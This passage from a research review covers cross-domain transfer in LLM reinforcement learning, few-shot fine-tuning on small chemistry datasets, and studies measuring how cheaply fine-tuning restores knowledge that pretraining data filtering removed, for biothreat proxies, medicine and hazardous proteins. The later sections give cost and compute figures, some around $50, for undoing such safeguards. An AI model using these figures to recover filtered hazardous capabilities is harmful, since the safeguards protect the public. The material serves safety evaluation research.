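Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in an earlier study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but they improved at logic, predicting what programs do, and reading tables mainly when trained on problems from that same subject. The results were similar at both sizes.

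Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to account for answer format by continuing each run until its scores levelled off. Every trained model had therefore probably learned the format, but the gains still include the improvement from learning it. They also scaled the colours in their matrix separately for each test, so a strong colour can represent a gain of only a few points.

In one study, transfer depended on difficulty as well as subject. Training on other subjects readily improved MATH500 scores but did much less for AIME, a harder mathematics competition, and almost nothing for the hardest tests. Compared with training on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, training on harder ones raised the AIME score by 5.9 points but lowered the score on a basic programming test by 9.2. A tester who measures transfer with easy questions could therefore overestimate how much it helps with difficult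 work.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that mathematics can help science. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA. The model started well above chance, so learning the format is a less likely explanation for the gain. However, in a survey of more than 20 models, most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas.

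The training method best predicted whether a model's gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks. Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher on it than models trained on worked solutions. Because the index uses relative gains, it is sensitive to low starting scores. For the 14-billion-weight model, most of the gain on other reasoning tasks came from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%.

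How close two subjects are seems to depend on the model being trained, not just on the subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the AI first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning keeps only the strategies that the training problems favour, in their original proportions. Suppose an AI approaches chemistry questions by calculation 20% of the time, by eliminating options 50% and by recall 30%, and mathematics training leaves only the first two. It now calculates 29% of the time (0.2/0.7) and never relies on recall. Questions that need calculation become easier for it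 and questions that need recall become harder, although the overlap between chemistry and mathematics hasn't changed. An AI with other habits could show the opposite result. They conclude that overlap determines which preferences carry over, but isn't enough to predict whether the other task benefits.

### The pretraining conjecture

Yang and colleagues, as well as Cheng, Hao and colleagues, conjecture that transfer depends on what pretraining covered. On this view, a model that has read a great deal of mathematics will get better at it from almost any practice in reasoning, but a model that has seen few knight-and-knave problems has little knowledge to draw on and needs to train on the problems themselves. In the terms used earlier, transfer between subjects would then be mostly elicitation, and subjects that don't benefit from it would need teaching.

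This is plausible and fits what is public about the Qwen models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens with extra science, programming and reasoning. But neither study measured how much of each subject was in the models' pretraining data. Their evidence that logic was rare came partly from its failure to benefit from other training, which is what the conjecture is meant to explain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of pretraining coverage from those of shared knowledge or the training procedure.

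Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) came closer to a proper test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling the pretraining themselves. They trained models with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting but only a varying number of the simplest problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models failed to transfer their skill to the rarer setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% they succeeded even on the longest problems.

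A little coverage can make a large difference, at least in this artificial case, although 1% of the 10 billion tokens is still 100 million. The later training also included the rarer setting, so the experiment shows that coverage helped the models learn from that training, not that practice in one subject improves another that the model never practises.

To test the conjecture directly, researchers could pretrain several copies of a model on text that differs only in the amount of geology. They would first have to teach every copy the answer format. Then they would give each copy the same chemistry fine-tuning and measure how many fewer geology examples it needed as a result. If the conjecture is right, this reduction should grow with the amount of geology in pretraining. If shared methods matter more, it should depend mainly on which science the fine-tuning covered. Researchers could make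 a similar comparison more cheaply by using models whose developers have already filtered a subject out of the pretraining data.

### Laboratory skill, model size and the number of examples

All the science scores above come from written questions, many of them multiple-choice. Planning an experiment, reading an instrument and working out why a procedure failed are different skills from answering such questions. Training that improves one of these skills may not improve the others, and a matrix of exam scores can't show whether it does. This matters more for laboratory sciences than for mathematics, where most of the work is producing a written answer.

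Model size is another uncertainty, because the reinforcement learning experiments above used models with at most 32 billion weights, and leading models are much larger. The limited evidence suggests that larger models benefit more from transfer. If Hernandez and colleagues' exponent applied, a hundredfold increase in weights would let the same pretraining replace almost six times as much target data. According to *CrossTrace* (2026), earlier work with the seven-subject MegaScience dataset found that the largest models gained most from training across the sciences. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how much larger models benefit from transfer, though the opposite results for Qwen and Gemma show that size isn't the only factor.

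Finally, 5,000 problems is a lot for a test of learning from few examples. At $5 each, the price assumed for the geology examples, they would cost $25,000. The final score also doesn't show whether the transfer came from the first 50 problems or the last 1,000. Li and colleagues' result suggests that some transfer needs very little data, but even their single problem took about 287,000 graded attempts. Small scientific datasets, such as those in chemistry, are a better test of how few examples a model needs.

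### What testers can know beforehand

Before any fine-tuning, a tester can make a reasonable list of pairs of skills where training on one may improve the other, by looking for shared facts, vocabulary or methods. A subject that is well covered in the model's pretraining data will probably improve with many kinds of fine-tuning, while one with little coverage will probably need examples of its own. These tendencies don't reliably predict how much training on one skill will affect another or, for a new model, even whether it will help or hurt. Training on the second skill may also affect the first differently.

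A transfer matrix for 20 skills takes 20 training runs and 400 test scores, and checking every ordered pair for order effects takes another 380 two-stage runs. It is more practical to measure the few pairs that bear on a safety decision, in the model at issue and in the direction that matters. Hernandez and colleagues got fairly stable estimates of their transfer coefficients from very few experiments, so a handful of small runs may be enough for a first estimate. If the estimated transfer from a harmless skill to a hazardous one is low, the harmless skill is a poor stand-in, but the hazardous skill may still be easy to learn from its own examples.

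## What models learn from small scientific datasets

Chemists and materials scientists often have fewer than a hundred measurements of the property they care about, which can take years to collect. Much of the evidence on learning a science from few examples therefore comes from their fields. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the datasets vary in size. In ChemPile, the largest collection of chemistry text, the biggest dataset has about three million times as many tokens as the smallest, a 1,935-token dataset on hydrogen storage materials.

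### From a table to questions and answers

Suppose a laboratory has a table of 160 liquids and their viscosities. To train a language model on it, a researcher turns each row into a question and an answer. The question, such as "What is the viscosity of benzene?", can give the molecule's name or its SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text (benzene is c1ccccc1). The answer is often 0 or 1, for a viscosity below or above the median. Splitting the table at the median makes both answers equally common, so guessing scores 50%. If temperature or a catalyst also matters, the researcher adds it to the question.

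Older machine learning methods need numerical inputs, so a chemist first has to describe each molecule by quantities such as its weight or number of rings. Random forests and XGBoost, two standard methods that combine many decision trees, then look for patterns in those numbers. They are a useful baseline because they start with no chemical information beyond those quantities. If a random forest predicts as well as the language model after training on the same examples, the language model's pretraining probably gave it little advantage.

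*Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (Jablonka, Schwaller and colleagues, 2024) made the question-and-answer approach widely known. One of its tasks was to predict whether an alloy of several metals forms a single phase. According to Shaastra's *Chemistry chatbot*, GPT-3 fine-tuned on 50 examples did as well as specialised models trained on more than 1,000. On other tasks, the fine-tuned models at least matched conventional methods when data were scarce.

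### Sixty molecules and a current model

The newest comparison uses much stronger models, but it puts the examples in the prompt instead of updating the weights. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 60 molecules with known values of a property and asked it to predict the values for 40 others. They compared it with 11 models pretrained on molecular structures, which they adapted to the same 60 molecules either by fine-tuning them or by training a small predictor on their representations. They repeated each test on 15 random splits of the same 100 molecules.

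They scored numerical predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse gets a negative score. The last row of the table is a yes-or-no task, which is scored on a similar scale where guessing scores 0.

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemistry model |
|---|---|---|
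| Total internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy change on dissolving in water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| LUMO energy | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Preference for oil over water | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Blocking the enzyme BACE1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The LUMO energy is the energy of a molecule's lowest empty electron orbital, and it helps determine how readily the molecule accepts an electron. The solubility score of −4.66 looks more like the result of a predictor that failed badly than a fair measure of chemistry models. A stronger baseline fed 43 standard calculated descriptors to a predictor pretrained on many kinds of tables. It scored 0.86 for the energy of dissolving, 0.70 for LUMO energy and 0.64 for solubility. Astra still did better on all three, but by smaller margins than those in the table.

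Prior knowledge can replace data when a model learns to predict total energy. Total energy depends mostly on how many atoms of each element a molecule contains, and the molecules in this dataset contain at most five elements. If a model has already learned this rule, it needs the examples only to estimate about five numbers, and 60 molecules are plenty for that. A model trained on millions of structures but no energies also has to learn the rule.

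To see how much data could make up for this knowledge, Ostarkov and colleagues gave the chemistry models more molecules for predicting LUMO energy. With 100 molecules, the best chemistry model reached 0.72, still below Astra's score with 60. With 1,000, it reached 0.91 and Astra reached 0.93. With 10,000, the best chemistry model reached 0.97. So to reach 0.85, Astra needed at most 60 examples, while the best chemistry model needed between 100 and 1,000.

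In 2023, Xie, Evangelopoulos and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3 to sort molecules into three classes by LUMO energy, the same property as in the 2026 study (*Fine-tuning GPT-3 for machine learning electronic and functional properties of organic molecules*). With fewer than 1,000 examples, its accuracy stayed below 60%, and a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points and bonds as links between them, did better. GPT-3 needed about 9,600 examples to pass 90%. The two studies differ in their molecules, scoring and way of learning, so we can't calculate a ratio of how much data each model needs. Even so, the contrast is large enough to suggest that results from models of GPT-3's generation greatly overstate how much data a current model needs.

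Astra might do better or worse if it were fine-tuned on the same 60 molecules. For the chemistry models with 100 molecules, both full fine-tuning and LoRA did worse than freezing the weights and training a predictor on top.

### Fine-tuning on hundreds of examples

The clearest learning curve for fine-tuning comes from a study of enzymes. Biochemists classify enzymes with four-part numbers. The first part gives the main type of reaction, and each later part narrows it down. Di Fruscia and Weber fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 to predict an enzyme's number from the molecules before and after its reaction. A separate task was to name the exact product of a reaction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

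| Training examples | Main class, XGBoost | Main class, Llama 8B | Main class, Llama 70B | First three parts, Llama 70B | Exact product, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.7 | 43.5 | 55.3 | 17.7 | 7.7 |
| 600 | 40.9 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 33.1 | 11.0 |
| about 1,800 | 54.0 | 86.4 | 91.7 | 49.2 | 25.9 |

Before training, the 70-billion-weight model got 29.6% of main classes right, so training on 200 examples nearly doubled its score. Little of that gain came from learning the answer format. The model already gave a usable answer 89.4% of the time before training, and if it had been equally accurate on the rest, its score would have risen by only about 3.5 points. After training on 200 examples, it also did slightly better than XGBoost trained on 1,800.

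XGBoost was a simple baseline, though, and specialised models remain well ahead of Llama. The best specialised model got the first three parts right for 91.6% of reactions, compared with 68.1% for Llama when each reaction counts equally. That model had the advantage of a much larger dataset.

Van Herck, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science*, fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights on 22 problems that working researchers brought to them, most with data that nobody had prepared for machine learning. The best language model beat both a random forest and XGBoost in more than 80% of the cases. This comparison slightly favours the language models, because it sets the best of three against the best of two, and many of the margins were small. In one case, a model trained on 80 examples predicted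 whether a liquid's viscosity was high or low with 80% accuracy, but the older methods did about as well.

Other groups report similar results for related tasks. Agarwal et al. (2025), in *Polymer Solubility Prediction Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict whether a solvent dissolves a polymer. The model was right for 90% of the soluble pairs and 83% of the insoluble ones. *Modular Multi-Task Learning for Chemical Reaction Prediction* (2026) found that LoRA predicted reactions from limited data about as accurately as full fine-tuning and made the model forget less.

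### Where small datasets failed

One of the 22 problems was to predict whether a catalytic reaction would give a yield above 50%. The chemists had 16 results, and the measurements were noisy because neither the starting material nor the product was very stable. Van Herck and colleagues adjusted the training settings and still got no useful model.

Another dataset had 25 attempts at making a porous material. After ten passes through 20 of them, the models hadn't learned to answer with a 0 or a 1. After 50 passes they averaged 89%, but only five attempts were left for testing, and random guessing would get at least four of those right about 19% of the time. If the researchers chose the number of passes by looking at the test results, the score is also too high. Results from fewer than about 30 measurements are best treated as tentative evidence that a model has learned something.

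Two hundred examples can be too few if the input is complicated. Van Herck and colleagues gave models X-ray scattering patterns, each a long series of numbers, and asked them to identify the structure of the nanoparticle that produced each pattern. With 1,800 patterns for training, the best model was 97% accurate at choosing among seven structures. With 200, it could not do even an easier version of the task in which all the answers were equally common.

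Rare successes cause a different difficulty. In a set of catalysts, only 3.8% were good enough to be interesting, so a model that labeled every catalyst poor would be 96.2% accurate but find none of the good ones. The researchers had to discard most of the poor catalysts to balance the set, which reduced a much larger table to 100 examples. Accuracy was then 79%.

A language model's general knowledge doesn't always help either. *MOTIF* (2026) reports that more than 65 attempts to improve a simple predictor of materials properties with numbers from a language model, such as its estimates of missing measurements, all failed. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes a project on concrete in which adding expert knowledge to a prompt that already contained examples did not improve predictions. The review *Materials Informatics* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can fail to improve a model much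 even when the dataset is sizeable.

### What makes a few examples enough

Models need less data to learn simpler answers. Each 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the answers in the 80 viscosity examples supplied at most 80 bits. That was enough for a rough division into high and low, but not enough to specify 80 precise values. The same pattern appears within the enzyme dataset, where Llama 70B, given 200 examples, reached 55.3% on the main class but only 17.7% on the first three parts. When Xie and colleagues asked for five classes of a similar property instead of three, accuracy fell from 92% to 60%, even with about 38,000 training examples. A claim that a model learned a task from 50 examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fine a distinction the task required.

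Pretraining helps most when it has covered both the subject and the way the question is written. In a study of how fast polymers form, with 23 measurements, one model was 76% accurate when the questions used SMILES and 57% when they used chemical names. Van Herck and colleagues found that the older methods won more often on problems about whole systems, such as desalination plants. They suggest that pretraining had included less about such specific problems. This is plausible, but the data for those problems also consist largely of numbers, which older methods handle well.

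The quality and choice of examples matter too. *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels for training and fine-tuning machine-learning force fields* (2026) fine-tuned models that predict the energies and forces in a group of atoms. These aren't language models, but training data for them is also scarce. With 100 examples picked at random, one model's average energy error was 6.66 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. With 100 examples selected by an algorithm, the error was 1.17, close to the 0.89 the model reached with the full dataset. If such gains carry over to language models, a tester who picks examples at random could overestimate how many well-chosen examples a model needs.

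### Whether the answers were already there

Many of these datasets are public, so a model may have seen the answers in pretraining. Fine-tuning on a few examples would then only have helped it recall them. Di Fruscia and Weber acknowledge this possibility for their enzyme reactions. The concern is realistic because models do recall published chemistry. In *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked general models for the starting materials in 1,000 reported syntheses. Without fine-tuning, the best model's first suggestion was right 53.8% of the time.

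One way to check is to question the model before training it. When Van Herck and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether molecules had high or low melting points, it was right 50% of the time. For viscosity, it was right 55% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-3.5 wasn't one of the models they fine-tuned, and it might have done better with a different prompt.

A made-up problem is a better check of whether a model learns from the fine-tuning examples, because nobody could have published its answers in a form the model would recognise. One of the 22 datasets consists of imaginary polymers, each a chain of 20 units labelled A or B, with simulated values for how strongly they stick to a surface. A fine-tuned Llama model classified these values as high or low with 96% accuracy, so it must have learned the pattern from the examples. However, XGBoost reached 94% and a random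 forest 90%, so the pattern was easy enough to learn without any pretraining.

Ostarkov and colleagues gave the models the same 60 molecules with the values shuffled, so that the examples taught nothing true. A model that still predicts well must be using something other than the examples. Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten Astra at predicting solubility and the energy of dissolving, but it also predicted both well with shuffled values, and the researchers suspect it had memorised the answers. They add that a strong model may instead disregard the labels and reason from the molecules' structures, as a chemist would on seeing oily molecules labelled as soluble.

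Either way, the 60 examples had taught Claude little about those properties, and much of its score came from what it could already do. A run with no examples would show this more directly than a run with shuffled examples, since false examples may mislead a model that would otherwise have answered well. Without such a run, we can't tell from Astra's scores how much it learned from the 60 molecules and how much it could already predict.

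The shape of the learning curve also helps to show whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or only unlocked enzyme classes it had memorised. If it had only unlocked them, most of the gain should have come early, as it did when researchers fine-tuned models with a hidden ability. Instead, Llama 70B's score rose from 55.3% to 73.5% and then 91.7% as the data grew ninefold. That looks more like teaching, although some memorised reactions could still have raised every point on the curve.

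Memorised answers probably explain part of the success on well-known public benchmarks, but they can't explain all of it. General knowledge of chemistry, unlike memorised answers, carries over to compounds that nobody has measured. The cleanest way to tell the two apart would be to test a model on measurements made after its pretraining data ended, and compare its scores with no examples, true examples and shuffled examples.

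### One property and competence in a science

Nearly all of these studies taught a model to fill in one column of a table. A chemist can also say why a prediction is likely to fail and what to measure next. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested how far the effects of learning one materials science task extend beyond that task. They fine-tuned models on four tasks: predicting two electrical properties, naming a crystal's symmetry class, and completing facts from a network of materials knowledge.

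Training on either band gaps or dielectric constants often helped models predict the other. GPT-4.1's typical error on dielectric constants fell from 16 to 7.9 after training only on band gaps, though the best model trained directly on dielectric constants reached 1.8. But models trained on band gaps identified the symmetry class correctly 13% to 35% of the time, no better than the 13% to 39% for models without that training.

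The best model's score on factual questions rose from about 5% to 68% after fine-tuning, but fine-tuned models did best on terms that had often been the answer to other training questions. The researchers conclude that the training had taught associations between words. A model could learn to link a ceramic with piezoelectricity (producing a voltage when squeezed) without any representation of why the ceramic behaves that way. When predicting numbers, models that had not been fine-tuned often repeated the same wrong value, so consistent answers were not evidence of knowledge.

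These datasets had thousands of examples or more. If that much training on one task didn't produce broad skill, a few dozen examples are unlikely to, except where they bring out skill the model already had. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that about 500 annotated passages were enough to train GPT-3 and Llama 2 to extract facts about materials from papers. But a model can extract a measurement correctly without being able to predict new ones, so this result isn't evidence of broad skill.

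To measure competence in a science, researchers would have to train a model on a small part of it and test the model on much more. They could take one harmless branch, for example the corrosion of metals, and write tests for perhaps a dozen skills, such as predicting several properties, reading an instrument's output, spotting a faulty measurement, explaining a surprising result and planning the next experiment. They would fine-tune copies of a model on 50, 200 and 1,000 examples covering only some of those skills, then test every copy on all of them, using metals and conditions absent from the training data. A copy with no fine-tuning and a copy fine-tuned on shuffled answers would serve as controls. Researchers could then estimate, for each skill, how many examples the model needs to reach a threshold score.

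Some of the tests would have to be done in a laboratory, because results depend on unwritten know-how and, as Alampara and colleagues point out, can depend on conditions nobody records, including the season. Experts could follow the model's plans without knowing which copy wrote each one, then compare how often the experiments worked. This would cost far more than scoring binary answers, so it makes sense to test only the copies that do well on the written tests.

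## How cheaply filtered knowledge can be restored

In most of the chemistry studies, nobody could tell how much a model had learned about its subject before fine-tuning. Experiments on models with filtered training data come closest to a direct test of acquisition speed, because the researchers removed the subject before pretraining and so know what is missing. They usually also train a model of the same size and design on the unfiltered data, and use its score as a target. They can then fine-tune the filtered model on the missing subject and measure how much training it needs to reach that score.

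A filtered model still knows subjects related to the one removed. For example, two of the studies below removed medicine but kept biology, so they measured how much training a model needs to catch up in one subject when it already knows a related one.

### The unfiltered twin

Filtering requires a way to recognise unwanted documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched each document for words on a list, then used a small trained model to judge the documents that contained several of them. The judging took less than 1% of the computing used to train the language model. OpenAI also filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

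In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call a filtered model's performance "recovered" once it equals the unfiltered model's on the same measure. Other studies use much the same definition. Under this definition, the relearning cost is the cost to threshold, where the threshold is the unfiltered model's result on the missing subject.

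Researchers usually fine-tune only the filtered model. This can make recovery look easier than it is, because part of the gain may come from adapting to the writing style of, say, medical papers. Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered version of their largest model and its unfiltered counterpart the same extra training. The two performed almost equally well, so in that case the recovery was more than an adaptation to style.

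Filters also make mistakes, so the knowledge they target is only approximately missing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the documents it should have caught, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the subject. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by only a third.

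In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering when half of the training data had no label. The filtered model was still trained on the unlabelled half, and it did as well on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove as an otherwise identical unfiltered model had done after 85% of its training. The researchers' own method concentrates what the model learns about each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network, which a developer can switch off before release. With half the labels missing, that method reduced the figure to 60%.

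### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. They tested the models on questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original public test, where guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model rated each answer without seeing the rest, and the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. These models showed no decline in unrelated abilities.

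The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. Earlier suppression methods had failed within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

A second round of fine-tuning, on text unrelated to biology, helps explain the difference because it quickly undid the suppression but had no effect on the filtered models. Unrelated text can't teach biology, so the suppressed models must have kept the knowledge. Fine-tuning therefore mostly elicits existing knowledge when it undoes suppression, but it mostly has to teach new knowledge to undo filtering.

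Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw the same contrast using medicine as a harmless stand-in. When they fine-tuned their models on medical papers, a model that had "unlearned" medicine after pretraining improved almost at once, while filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion weights, a filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned one if the filter had removed whole documents, and 13 times as many if it had removed individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred.

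A factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the tenfold difference in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. This may be partly because *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers, which any model can lower a little by adapting to their style. The unlearning methods and the subjects also differed, so the size of filtering's advantage over suppression is uncertain, though the advantage itself is well supported.

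Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made filtered knowledge harder to restore by adjusting the weights at intervals during pretraining so that the model got worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A model with about 1 billion weights trained this way needed 20 times as many tokens to catch up on medicine as one trained with filtering alone. Its general abilities suffered little, though it lost more in biology than in other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had instead supplemented filtering by training models on false information about the removed subject, and found no convincing benefit.

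### What larger models lose, and what it costs to restore

Filtering takes more away from larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how little computing an unfiltered model would need to be as bad at medicine as a filtered one. For their largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computing when the filter worked on words and phrases, and about 1/30 when it worked on whole documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

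The 7,000 figure measures how far behind the filtered model starts, not how much training it needs to relearn the subject. A model that starts far behind can still catch up quickly, because fine-tuning concentrates on the one subject it lacks, while pretraining covers everything.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They tentatively suggest that what a small model learns from text on any subject is mostly general knowledge of language, which it can also get from other text. They think a larger model also learns things specific to the subject, which filtering removes.

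In the protein study, in which AISI took part, Maiwald and colleagues tested whether this holds outside ordinary language. A protein language model is trained on chains of amino acids, as a text model is trained on sentences, and learns to fill in amino acids that researchers have hidden. They trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without a class of proteins that raises safety concerns. Filtering made the models worse at predicting proteins in that class and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. In one test, the models predicted how changes to a protein would affect it. The largest unfiltered model did better than the smallest on both kinds of protein. With the same increase in size, the filtered models improved 99% as much on ordinary proteins but only 36% as much on the removed class.

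Fine-tuning on the removed material then restored performance at every size. The table gives the computing cost for the most expensive measure, at $4 per chip-hour. The costs are ranges because the researchers scored the models only at intervals.

| Weights | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

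Recovery made the 650-million-weight models slightly worse at ordinary proteins, by less than a tenth of the gap that the fine-tuning had closed. Each configuration had only one pretraining run, so chance could explain some of the differences between sizes, but it couldn't plausibly explain how little fine-tuning recovery took. In its own summary of the study, AISI calls filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

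A model may recover filtered knowledge without seeing examples of all of it. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied a genome model whose developers had left a hazardous category of material out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on part of that category and tested it on a part they had held back. When the two parts were closely related, less than an hour of one chip's time was enough for the model to predict the held-back material about as well as the ordinary material from its pretraining. When they were more distantly related, much longer training brought a modest improvement in one case and no significant improvement in the other.

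When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some groups of proteins, the damage stayed mostly within those groups, so knowledge of one group was not simply substituting for knowledge of another. Like the previous result, this fits the idea that transfer falls off quickly as topics become less related. A filter that removes a narrow topic but leaves closely related material available may be easy to undo, while undoing a broad filter requires finding the right material.

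Wei and colleagues had no version of their model trained on unfiltered data, so they compared it with a different kind of model trained without filtering. The comparison shows that fine-tuning restored some of the knowledge lost to filtering, but not what fraction.

### Whether filtering gets harder to undo as models grow

Experiments on small models would be reassuring about large ones if filtering became harder to undo as models grew. Rathi and Radford report that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to regain the filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues report that the share grows with model size, and note that this contradicts the earlier finding.

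Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies divide by. Suppose a model needs n tokens of fine-tuning to recover and had T tokens of pretraining. A token costs about the same to process at either stage, so

relearning share = n / T

whether the share is of tokens or of computing. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, roughly in proportion to their size, which is the usual way to spend a computing budget well. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If n rises with size but more slowly than size itself, the share falls in the first design and rises in the second.

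Glarou and Jaggi's figures for medicine show how much the choice of unit matters. They pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per weight. The table gives their results for filtering alone, and the last two columns are calculated from those results.

| Weights (millions) | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens | Computing to recover (smallest model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 130,000 | 0.0058% | 1 |
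| 224 | 120,000 | 0.0027% | 1.8 |
| 521 | 120,000 | 0.0012% | 4.3 |
| 1,030 | 100,000 | 0.0005% | 7.0 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens fell by about a quarter, the share fell twelvefold and the computing rose sevenfold. The same experiments could therefore support the conclusion that filtering gets easier to undo as models grow or that it gets harder, depending on the measure.

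This makes the protein results look less contrary. From 150 million to 650 million weights, model size grew by a factor of 4.3, while the number of tokens needed rose by a factor of two to four. If the pretraining data had grown in step with model size, the tokens needed would have fallen as a share of that data here too, unless the extra pretraining had also widened the gap. It might have, because the effect of filtering was still growing when the researchers stopped training. From 650 million to 3 billion weights, the measured ranges are too wide to show whether the number of tokens rose at all.

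The results still differ in that the number of tokens needed rose with model size over part of the protein range but stayed flat or fell slightly for medicine. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. They found that larger models did learn faster from each step, but also had a larger gap to close, which outweighed the faster learning. For medicine the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. Nobody has shown why, but the subject could be the reason, or the loss on medical papers could be easier to reach than it looks.

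Roland and colleagues' evidence suggests that filtering gets harder to undo as models grow. They fine-tuned filtered models of every size on the same small sample of the missing material, and the larger models regained less of what they lacked. But they point out that a fixed sample is a smaller share of a larger model's training data, and they stopped before the models recovered. The amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery could therefore rise quickly with model size, or it could rise slowly and still exceed the amount they used.

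Glarou and Jaggi's added suppression has the most encouraging trend. The number of tokens needed to undo it rose from 390,000 at the smallest model size to 2.09 million at the largest, but fell as a share of pretraining from about 0.017% to 0.010%. The experiments stop at about 1 billion weights, and the researchers make no claim about larger models or truly hazardous subjects.

For someone deciding whether to release a model, the absolute amount of compute needed to restore filtered knowledge matters more than the share. That amount rises with model size in both studies that allow the calculation, but how fast it rises is uncertain. It grows in proportion to the number of weights if the number of tokens stays constant, and with the square of the number of weights if the tokens grow in proportion to the weights.

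### Ten thousand steps or fifty dollars

Researchers also disagree about how to describe the *Deep Ignorance* result. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced it, Stephen Casper, a co-author then at AISI, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues, some also from AISI, describe the filtering in the same experiment as a safeguard that someone could reverse for less than $100.

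Their estimate assumes that the reported computing time covers four fine-tuning runs. One full run then takes close to 10 hours on a single chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. This agrees with a separate calculation that counts six operations per weight per token, which gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for 305 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights. Restoring filtered knowledge to the 3-billion-weight protein model took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The two results therefore involve similar amounts of computing, although one supports calling filtering resistant and the other supports calling it not durable.

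The number 10,000 can also be read in two ways. O'Brien and colleagues stopped their test there, so it partly reflects the length of the test. They present it as the amount of training that the filtered models withstood, which would make it a lower bound on the training needed for relearning, while Maiwald and colleagues present it as an upper bound. The difference matters little when the training costs $50, since a test ten times longer would still cost only $500, but it would matter for a model a thousand times as expensive to train.

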